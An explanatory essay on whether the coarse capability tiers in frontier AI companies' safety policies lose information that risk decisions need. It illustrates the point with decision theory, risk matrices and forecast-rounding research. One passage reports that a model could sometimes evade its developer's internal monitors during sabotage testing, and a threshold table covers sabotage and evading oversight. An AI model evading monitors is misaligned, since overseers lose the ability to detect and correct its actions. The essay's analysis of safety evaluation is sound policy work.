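# Do Coarse Capability Tiers in Frontier AI Safety Policies Discard Risk Information That Decisions Need?

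## What are capability tiers, and which decisions depend on them?

A capability tier is a category that an AI company assigns to a model based on how much the model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, test for such abilities before releasing a model and often during training. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. One might test whether a model can coach a novice through making a known biological agent, and another might test whether it can break into a well-defended computer system. Each company also publishes a safety policy that describes in words the abilities the company regards as dangerous. Each such description is called a capability threshold. When a model reaches a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards: filters against misuse, limits on access,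 monitoring, and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers with a policy of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three. A model's tier affects whether the company may release it, how freely staff may use it internally, whether training may continue and how strongly the company must guard the weights. Test suites produce scores, and experts hold opinions with varying confidence, but a tier is one of only two or three labels. Coarsening means replacing a graded estimate, such as a probability, a score or a range, with one of a few categories. It can happen at several points between the first test and the release.

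### From a test score to a release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example to follow because OpenAI wrote about it at almost every stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure.

Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. Recording only whether the model passed this threshold discards how far it exceeded it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, because the test has no harder questions left. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers in training, so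 it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. More generally, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model, and nobody has measured how large the gap may be.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside testing. For Astra, experts had the model work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI describes the group's finding as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, with no formula for turning scores into a finding. A yes-or-no finding can leave out disagreement among the experts and doubts about the quality of a test.

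The group makes its judgement against a written threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's top cybersecurity tier, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The tier alone therefore doesn't show which condition a model met, whether it met both, or how sure the company is. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September the company believed that Astra met the threshold. A "cannot rule out" finding is a decision to treat a model as over the threshold because the evidence does not show that it is under it, even though the capability has not been demonstrated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development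 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records that the August finding was enough for the company to extend monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, without waiting for stronger evidence.

Once a model has a tier, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the risk that remains. The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is another yes-or-no judgment, and it can leave out the estimate of remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

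OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. The people who decided on the release therefore used distinctions that the "Critical" tier does not include.

### The thresholds now in force

The table below abridges version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In the table, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The numbered security levels follow a scale for protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, with higher levels defending against stronger attackers.

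| Company | Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (8 July 2026) | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Misuse filters, access controls, testing against circumvention, and security, all at least at the existing "ASL-3" standard |
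| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, given its access and autonomy | An account of capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports |
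| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly help to double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI (15 April 2025) | Biology and chemistry: High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release |
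| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle of a threat without human help | Halt in development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity: High | Remove existing bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
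| OpenAI | Cybersecurity: Critical | Meet either of the two conditions described above | The same halt |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement: High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | High-standard security |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement: Critical | Fully automate AI research, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | The same halt |
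| Google DeepMind (17 April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | Safeguards and a review of remaining risk before external release |
| Google DeepMind | The same domain, cyberattack, and (provisionally) harmful manipulation: Critical | Add to expected harm at a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case; security level 2+ |
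| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness: Tracked | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out serious damage to human control | Periodic reviews of misalignment risk, which also cover internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration of AI research: Critical | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (through actual use) | Safety case before external and high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
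| Google DeepMind | Automation of AI research: Critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | The same, with security level 4, which the company wants the whole field to adopt |

For Anthropic, the last column shows what the company plans to do itself. A separate column in its policy lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following these if other companies don't because, it argues, less careful rivals would then set the pace of AI development.

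All three policies have changed structure since their first versions. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own set of safeguards. The "ASL-3" label in the table is left over from that system. Version 3.0 replaced the levels with the current table of thresholds in February 2026. Under the table's industry-wide column, developers should make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, or which measures would then be enough. It acknowledged that a drawback of this flexibility is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

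OpenAI began in 2023 with four levels, low, medium, high and critical, and dropped the lower two in April 2025, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk, so release depended on the line between medium and high. Apparently no decision depended on the line between low and medium, which is consistent with OpenAI's explanation. The April 2025 revision also allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards, which changed the rule far more than dropping two labels did.

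Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a tier in April 2026. Its Tracked levels sit below the Critical Capability Levels it had used since May 2024 and cover significant risks that appear at lower capability. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's version may soon change. The company applied its 2025 wording to Astra, but in August 2026 it promised to revise the framework. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it was still working on rules for the safety documentation a large training run should need before it continues.

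### Capability and risk

Every tier in the table describes an ability or, in two of the research thresholds, an effect that the ability has had. Risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm and its size, depends on the model's abilities and also on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to do damage, what obstacles they face, and what they could have done without the model.

Google DeepMind builds this distinction into its procedure. Staff first assess "inherent" risk by comparing a model's abilities with the thresholds as if there were no safeguards. If the model has reached a threshold, they assess the "residual" risk of the planned release. They may consider how well the safeguards work, whether the release is small and private or large and public, whether a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker protection, and how often people have tried to misuse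 models at that level. If the model has reached no threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable, whether the model is just below a threshold or far below it. However, the company does set earlier "alert thresholds" to catch a model that might reach a threshold before the next full assessment.

A model offered to a few vetted testers and the same model with its weights free to download would therefore share a tier but differ greatly in risk. Tier and risk can also move in opposite directions over time. In tests where people or programs tried to persuade the models to ignore their restrictions on cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The risk may not have fallen, because attackers can try again and a successful request to a stronger model gives them more help. But a reader who knew only that OpenAI's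 cybersecurity tier had risen from High to Critical would not know that refusals had also risen, and so would have no reason to ask whether the risk had fallen.

A policy could instead set a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability or expected size of a harm. None of the three companies sets a numerical one. OpenAI comes closest on size. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Anthropic requires more analysis. Its Risk Reports must assess, for each type of threat, the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. The chief executive and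 a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about release or development. But the assessment can be entirely in words, without numbers, in which case it may be no more precise than a tier.

### A rule for deciding and a format for publishing

Critics of capability tiers often conflate two complaints. The first is that a company that acts only on whether a model is over a line may choose the wrong safeguards for a model that is just over it or far over it. The second is that outsiders who see only the tier cannot check the company's decision or make their own decisions. Either problem can occur without the other, since a company could act on the tier alone but publish every score, or weigh careful probabilities in private but publish only the tier.

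Astra's launch shows why the difference matters. OpenAI published benchmark scores and refusal rates alongside the tier, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported unwelcome findings, including that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. System cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, also often list scores next to the tier. But readers usually cannot tell whether this detail affected the decision, or whether the company would have chosen the same safeguards for any model in the tier.

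Companies can also use detailed risk information that the public does not see. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for each category, its reasoning and, for models above High, information about safeguards, but it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to release the Safeguards Report, which contains its assessment of remaining risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with some passages removed, and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Its policy requires outside review if the cuts are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not judge whether to agree with the conclusions, but only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

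Published scores are also not estimates of risk. Converting a 100% score on ExploitBench into a probability of harm requires assumptions about attackers, safeguards and targets that the benchmark does not contain. The two complaints also call for different remedies. If outsiders see too little, a company can keep its tiers and publish more of the information it already has. If the rule picks the wrong safeguards, more disclosure will only make the mistake easier to spot, and the company has to move its tier boundaries, add new ones, or base its decisions directly on the estimates.

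## When does sorting risk into tiers lose something a decision needs?

Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it can change what they do. Its value is the expected loss from the best choice they can make without it, minus the expected loss if they see it before choosing. A company that replaces a probability with a tier gives up the value of whatever information the tier leaves out, which may be large for one decision and zero for another.

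### A company with two safeguards

In an invented example, a model could cause a harm costing $100 billion. The company knows the annual probability of the harm, p, and wants the lowest expected cost. It can buy safeguard A, which costs $50 million a year and halves the probability. Buying A changes the expected annual cost from $100 billion × p to $50 million + $50 billion × p, which is lower whenever p is above 0.1%.

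A single cutoff at 0.1% creates two tiers, and for this decision they are as useful as the exact probability. A is the right choice for a model at 0.3% and for one at 3%, so a company that knows only that a model is above 0.1% makes the same choice as one that knows the exact probability.

Suppose engineers then develop safeguard B, which costs $400 million a year and cuts the probability by 90%. The expected cost with B is $400 million + $10 billion × p. This is lower than the expected cost with A when p is above 0.875%, so the company needs a second tier boundary there. If it keeps only the first boundary, some models will share a tier even though different safeguards are best for them. The table gives expected annual costs, in millions of dollars, for two such models. The last row is for a company that knows only that its model is equally likely to be either one.

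| | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 0.2% | 200 | **150** | 420 |
| Model at 1.8% | 1,800 | 950 | **580** |
| One or the other (average 1.0%) | 1,000 | 550 | **500** |

With only the shared label, the company does best to choose B for both models, at an average cost of $500 million. With separate estimates, it chooses A for the first and B for the second, and the average falls to $365 million. The estimates are therefore worth $135 million a year per model. All of the saving comes from the first, safer model, on which the company would otherwise have spent too much.

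Sorting risk into tiers can also lead to too little protection. If the riskier model were at 1.4% instead of 1.8%, the average would be 0.8%, and a company with only the label would choose A for both models, which is too weak for the riskier one. Its average cost would be $450 million, against $345 million with separate estimates.

The company can avoid most of this loss without a very precise risk estimate. Choosing wrongly between A and B costs nothing if the risk is 0.875%, and the cost rises by $40 million for every tenth of a percentage point the risk is above or below that. Mistaking a risk of 0.85% for 0.90% therefore costs $10 million. Mistaking 0.2% for 1.8% costs $270 million, and the opposite mistake costs $370 million.

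### Blackwell's result

A general theorem in David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) covers this example. Blackwell called any procedure an "experiment" if its results depend, perhaps with some randomness, on the true state of the world. One experiment is at least as informative as another if, whatever actions are available, it lets a decision-maker attain every pattern of expected losses that the other does. Blackwell showed that this holds if someone could use the first experiment's results to imitate the second's without knowing the true state.

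Economists now call this kind of imitation garbling. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the result in modern terms, that in every decision problem, any Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with the original signal as with a garbled version of it. A Bayesian decision-maker updates probabilities on new evidence and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Sorting estimates into tiers is a simple kind of garbling. Anyone who has the estimate and knows the cutoffs between tiers can work out the tier, so they can follow any plan that relies on it and do at least as well as someone who has only the tier.

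The tier is just as good as the exact probability when the same option is cheapest at every probability in the tier. A graph of the lowest cost the company can achieve at each value of p shows why. It has three straight segments, for no safeguard, A and B, and gets less steep at 0.1% and again at 0.875%. If two points lie on the same segment, the cost at their average probability equals the average of their costs. If there is a bend between them, the cost at the average probability is higher. In the example, it is $500 million rather than $365 million. Blackwell's proof relies on the same property of curves that bend this way.

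A tier therefore discards no information a decision needs if one action is best for every estimate inside it. When each action's expected loss is a straight-line function of the probability, as here, a decision never needs more tiers than there are actions to choose from.

This also applies to very cautious decision-makers. Blackwell proved that ranking experiments by average loss gives the same result as ranking them by the worst expected loss across the possible states. So a company that plans for the worst case has no reason, on these grounds, to prefer a tier to the estimate behind it.

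The 1951 paper left open whether the rule also holds in reverse when there are more than two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reported that two other statisticians had since proved that it does for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended the result to experiments without that restriction. So if one signal cannot be used to reproduce another, it is worse for some decision. For example, you can't always work out which side of a 0.875% cut a model is on from its side of a 0.1% cut, or the other way around, so each cut is better for some decisions. Adding a cut to an existing set never loses information, but moving one may help some users and hurt others. OpenAI's removal of its low and medium levels apparently did not harm its own release decisions, but outsiders who wanted early notice that models were approaching High lost information.

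Extra precision can also be worthless. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives conditions under which the first small piece of information is worth nothing, and others under which its value is positive or infinite. A company that estimates p at 1.0% gains nothing from a test that can only change the estimate to 0.95% or 1.05%, because it would choose B either way.

Blackwell's theorem assumes a single decision-maker who gets the information for free and knows how it was produced. It still holds for a noisy estimate if the user knows how noisy the estimate is and can discount it, although nobody may know this for frontier AI. The theorem also takes the signal as given, so it does not cover a reporter who has an interest in the answer and might be able to skew a probability more easily than a tier. It also ignores the time that people need to think. Wynants, van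 Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that doctors and patients usually decide better with a continuous estimate of risk than with a risk group. They make an exception for situations such as emergency medicine, where staff have little time to deliberate and benefit from risk groups that each have a recommended treatment.

### Where the losses are largest

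A fixed set of tiers can become outdated when new actions become available. Suppose the company in the example gains a third safeguard, C, which costs $150 million a year and cuts the probability by 75%. The best action now changes at 0.1%, 0.4% and about 1.67%. The old cut at 0.875% falls inside the range where C is best, so it no longer separates models that need different treatment. A new safeguard that costs $300 million and cuts the probability by 70% would not have this effect, because it would never be the cheapest choice.

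Real companies have many more options than this, as OpenAI's mix of measures for Astra showed. A company loses little by having a tier if it uses its full evidence to set such measures, but it may lose a lot if it applies one fixed package to every model in the tier.

Users with different stakes need different cutoffs. Suppose an insurer would have to pay $20 billion if the harm occurred and could pay for safeguard A itself. For the insurer, A is worth buying only when the risk is above 0.5%. The company has set its own cutoffs correctly, at 0.1% and 0.875%, but publishes only the tier. Two equally likely models, with risks of 0.2% and 0.8%, share the middle tier. The company loses nothing by grouping them, since it wants A for both, but the insurer wants A only for the second. If the insurer knows only the tier, its average cost is $100 million whether or not it buys A. With the risk estimates,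 it could reduce that to $85 million. If it copied the company, it would spend $50 million on the 0.2% model to reduce its expected loss by $20 million.

Something similar happens in real cyber insurance. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* describes research on the categories organisations use to sort cyberattacks. These categories were designed mainly to help organisations identify and manage risks, and the researchers found that categories suited to this are not necessarily suited to forecasting the cost of future attacks.

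A company can set tier boundaries where its own best action changes. A published tier keeps all the information its readers need only if those boundaries also suit the decisions of every insurer, regulator and customer who relies on it. This is much less likely, so tiers can lose more needed information when they are the only thing published than when a company uses them as an internal rule.

Even for a single user, the cut may be in the wrong place. Wynants and colleagues give a formula for placing it, which assumes that the estimates match the true frequencies. The threshold is the loss from intervening unnecessarily, divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of intervening when needed. For safeguard A, this gives the same 0.1% as before. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They scored outcomes by the percentage of patients who would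 die or suffer severe complications: 5 for unnecessary surgery, 95 for a missed cancer and 15 for a cancer that doctors catch. The benefit of catching a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

A statistical rule that chose the cutoff with the fewest mistakes in the data gave 31%. This rule counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. At 31%, the model caught 88% of cancers and flagged 15% of harmless tumours, compared with 98% and 39% at 6%.

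Setting a cutoff slightly wrong adds little cost. If the company in the safeguard example set its cutoff at 1.0% instead of 0.875%, only models between these figures would get the wrong safeguard, and none would cost more than an extra $50 million. But judging whether an error is small requires some idea of costs and probabilities. Without numerical limits on risk in the AI companies' policies, outsiders cannot check the companies' cutoffs this way.

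Tiers are also hard to add up. Suppose ten models each have a 0.09% annual chance of causing the $100 billion harm. All ten fall below the 0.1% cut, and buying A for any one of them would cost slightly more than it saved. Together they carry an expected loss of $900 million a year. A government might be able to protect against all ten at once, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If this cost $400 million and cut the risk by 90%, it would save $810 million in expected losses. But if the government knew only that all ten models were in the bottom tier, it could only place the expected loss between zero and $1 billion.

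Separate probabilities would at least give the government a starting point, but they would not entirely solve this problem. Adding them gives the right total only if the models' risks are distinct. If attackers would use whichever model was best, the sum counts the same attack several times.

Finally, tiers don't show how risk changes within a tier. Suppose three successive models have risks of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. Safeguard A is right for all of them, so the shared tier loses no information needed to choose a safeguard while each is in use. If the risk doubles again, the fourth model will be at 1.6% and will need B. If B takes a year to build, a company that had tracked the risk estimates could have it ready, but one that waited for the tier to change would have to delay the release or run the fourth model with A for a year, at an expected cost of $850 million instead of $560 million with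 B. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to give this kind of warning.

### How risk matrices get the order wrong

In all these examples, a higher tier at least means a higher risk, but this can fail when a rating combines two or more scales. Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green (low) to red (high).

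*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the first is rated medium because a single ounce is negligible, while the second is rated high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds over a week. The comparison assumes that harm depends on the total weight spilled, which may be wrong if small spills evaporate or are easy to clean up.

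The cells of a risk matrix cannot exactly follow lines of equal risk. Cox's analysis takes risk to be probability multiplied by impact. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that hazards of equal risk then lie along a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox proposed some modest requirements that a matrix could still meet. For example, every red hazard should be riskier than every green one, and a hazard that steadily worsens should not jump straight from green to red. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all the requirements: green along the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell and yellow everywhere else.

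Ratings can even be worse than random guesses if the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with frequency 0.70 and severity 0.05 gets a medium rating because it is high on one scale, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.035. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. In this setup, every hazard with a low rating is riskier than every hazard with a medium one, so the matrix ranks every pair of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard incorrectly. Flipping a coin would rank half of those pairs correctly on average.

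Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more frequent infections tended to be less severe (rank correlation −0.81), but the matrix never put a less risky infection in a higher tier than a riskier one. Misrankings appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The real data did confirm another of Cox's criticisms, that a single rating can cover very different risks, since the low tier alone spanned a thousandfold range.

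The test was small, and the researchers assigned severity by judgement, in powers of ten. It suggests that the worst-case result depends on where the hazards fall, and that the loss of detail within a tier may be the more common problem. Vatanpour and colleagues advise organisations to keep using matrices to start discussions about risk, but not to let them determine the decision. They also quote a warning in an international standard that matrix ratings can't be added up, so no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one.

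Better design can remove some of these errors. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, consider a weather service that issues a warning when any category of rainfall has at least a 10% chance. One forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each, and nobody gets a warning. Another gives moderate rain an 11% chance and rules out anything worse, and the public gets a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast is more threatening, because it implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, compared with 11% in the second. Taggart and Wilke therefore redefine the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and so on, and ask forecasters to rate all of them. The first forecast then also triggers at least a yellow warning. The public still sees only a few warning levels, but forecasters derive them from probabilities.

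AI companies' capability tiers may share some of the faults of risk matrices. A model just below the thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and AI research would be in no high tier, even if it posed more total risk than a model just above one threshold and otherwise harmless. The tiers also combine several scales. In biology, OpenAI's High tier is about help for novices, while its Critical tier is partly about help for experts, who are far fewer. A High model could therefore pose more total risk than a Critical one, even though each attack by an expert might do more damage.

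### What statisticians lose by splitting a measurement

Medical researchers often sort a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, into "high" and "low" groups before testing whether it predicts an outcome, and this loses information. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting at the median reduces a study's power to detect a relation by as much as discarding a third of the data would. In one model of a liver disease, using the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation in the data than splitting it at the median.

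The loss shrinks quickly as the number of groups rises. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the law of total variance, which splits the variation in any quantity into variation between group averages and variation within groups. Group labels preserve only the variation between averages. For a normally distributed measurement sorted into equal-sized groups, that is 64% of the total with two groups, 79% with three, 86% with four and 90% with five. The 36% lost with two groups is close to the loss of about a third that Altman and Royston report, and they too conclude that little may be lost with four or five groups.

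These percentages assume that the measurement has a bell-shaped distribution and a straight-line relation to the outcome. A median split also puts half of the cases on each side, whereas companies intend a capability threshold to pick out rare and extreme models. Risk may also rise very steeply near the top of the scale, and Altman and Royston point out that splitting data into two groups cannot reveal such a curve. They also warn that trying several cuts and keeping the most convincing one exaggerates the difference between the groups. OpenAI chooses its indicative thresholds before testing, which guards against a similar temptation.

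Above all, the medical figures measure how well researchers can learn from many patients with known outcomes, not how much worse a decision becomes. If safeguard A is the only one available, a single cut at 0.1% discards most of the variation in risk without making the company's decision any worse. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* makes the same distinction in its guidance for cancer researchers, noting that doctors need categories to make decisions but statisticians don't need them for analysis. A company might therefore reasonably act on a tier, but researchers studying how test scores relate to later incidents would need the scores themselves.

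Such research would have few incidents to study, since the harms that the top tiers describe are meant to be extremely rare. This weakens the statistical case against cut-offs. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a paper on coronary care patients, argues that a continuous model fitted to few outcomes may be unstable and may need assumptions that the data cannot support. Cut-offs that doctors choose in advance can then be a sensible compromise.

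## How much accuracy do forecasts lose when they are rounded into a few bins?

The safeguard examples assumed that the company knew the probability of harm, but in practice people have to estimate it. A sceptic could say that nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. If that is right, sorting estimates into tiers discards only noise. Intelligence analysts have long defended vague language on the same grounds. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran the first direct test of this objection, using forecasts about world politics.

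### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers estimated the percentage chance of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. Some volunteers worked alone and others in teams, and a random subset took an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year the project named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

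The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and rescored it. The numbers of bins match the ways analysts express uncertainty. A phrase such as "we assess" implies only that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. US intelligence guidelines list seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". The study tested seven bins both with equal widths and with the official 2015 boundaries, which are narrow at the ends ("remote" means 1–5%) and wider in between.

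Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers treated each question as one observation. For each question, they calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened a group's average score, then took the mean and median across questions. The table gives the mean, with the median in brackets.

| | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
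|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Loss with two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Loss with three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Loss with seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Loss with seven official bins | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

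Every group lost accuracy, and better groups lost more. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft covering 288 questions, found that rounding to the official seven bins worsened scores on 72% of questions, and rounding to two or three bins worsened them on 86%.

The superforecasters' 562% is the average of the percentage increases on each question, so it can't be applied to the group's mean score of 0.093. Doing so would give a score of about 0.62, but with two bins every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, and the worst possible score is 0.75², or about 0.56. The average is so high because of easy questions. If superforecasters score 0.002 on a question, moving their forecasts to 25% raises the score to about 0.06, an increase of roughly 3,000%. On a hard question the score may barely change. The median increase of 141.7% is a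 better guide to a typical question, and it still means that the score more than doubled.

### Why small probabilities suffer most

A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance scores 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. Rounding to three equal bins changes the forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest bin, and raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as high. With seven equal bins, the forecast becomes 7.1% and the score becomes 0.005. The official "remote" bin has a midpoint of about 3%, which gives a score of 0.0009.

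Rounding 2% up to 16.7% makes the forecast more accurate in the rare cases where the event happens. If events with a 2% forecast really do happen 2% of the time, rounding worsens the average score from 0.020 to 0.041, which is about double. The 70-fold increase applies to most individual questions, because the event usually doesn't happen.

The study also reports how the losses from rounding into seven equal bins varied across the probability scale. For superforecasters, rounding within the lowest bin (0–14%) worsened scores by 85.8% on average and 32.2% at the median, compared with 1.8% and 1.0% in the middle bin. For forecasters as a whole, rounding within the lowest bin worsened scores by 3.4% on average but improved them by 0.5% at the median. Under a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding this wider group's extreme forecasts improved the median score by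 7.5%. Many of these forecasters were overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts towards the middle.

Discussing an early version of the research, Friedman told the Early Warning Project for *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that forecasters gained most from precision at very small probabilities, and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% one. In the published breakdown, superforecasters did gain most at very small probabilities, but for everyone else the evidence for fine distinctions is stronger between about 15% and 85%.

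### How much of the loss comes from the midpoints?

A reader who knows that most forecasts in the lowest bin are near 2% will take "low" to mean less than 16.7%, and so will lose less accuracy.

Rounding forecasts into bins can lose accuracy in two ways. If forecasts match true frequencies, replacing a probability p with a value m adds (p − m)² to the expected Brier score. Averaged over a bin, this equals the variance of the forecasts within the bin plus the squared distance between their mean and m. The variance is the loss from leaving out differences between forecasts in the same bin. The squared distance is the loss from misreading the label, and it disappears if the reader uses the bin's true mean.

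Suppose that 90% of the forecasts in the lowest of three bins are at 2% and the other 10% are at 20%, so their mean is 3.8%. Rounding them all to the bin's midpoint, 16.7%, adds 0.0195 to the average score, and 85% of that comes from using the midpoint instead of the mean. If the forecasts were split evenly between 2% and 20%, using the midpoint would account for 28% of the loss.

The real forecasts clustered at the ends of the scale, with 19% of them at exactly 0% or 100%, so rounding to the bin midpoints could account for much of the published loss. Friedman and colleagues checked this by rounding to the average forecast in each bin instead. The 2015 draft reports that this reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant. The 2018 article reports only that the findings are robust to the change. Rounding therefore does seem to reduce accuracy, but the percentages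 in the table probably overstate how much a well-informed reader would lose.

Readers who don't know what probability a label stands for could lose more accuracy than rounding alone would cause. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Giving him the midpoint of the bin containing 30% would have misled him less.

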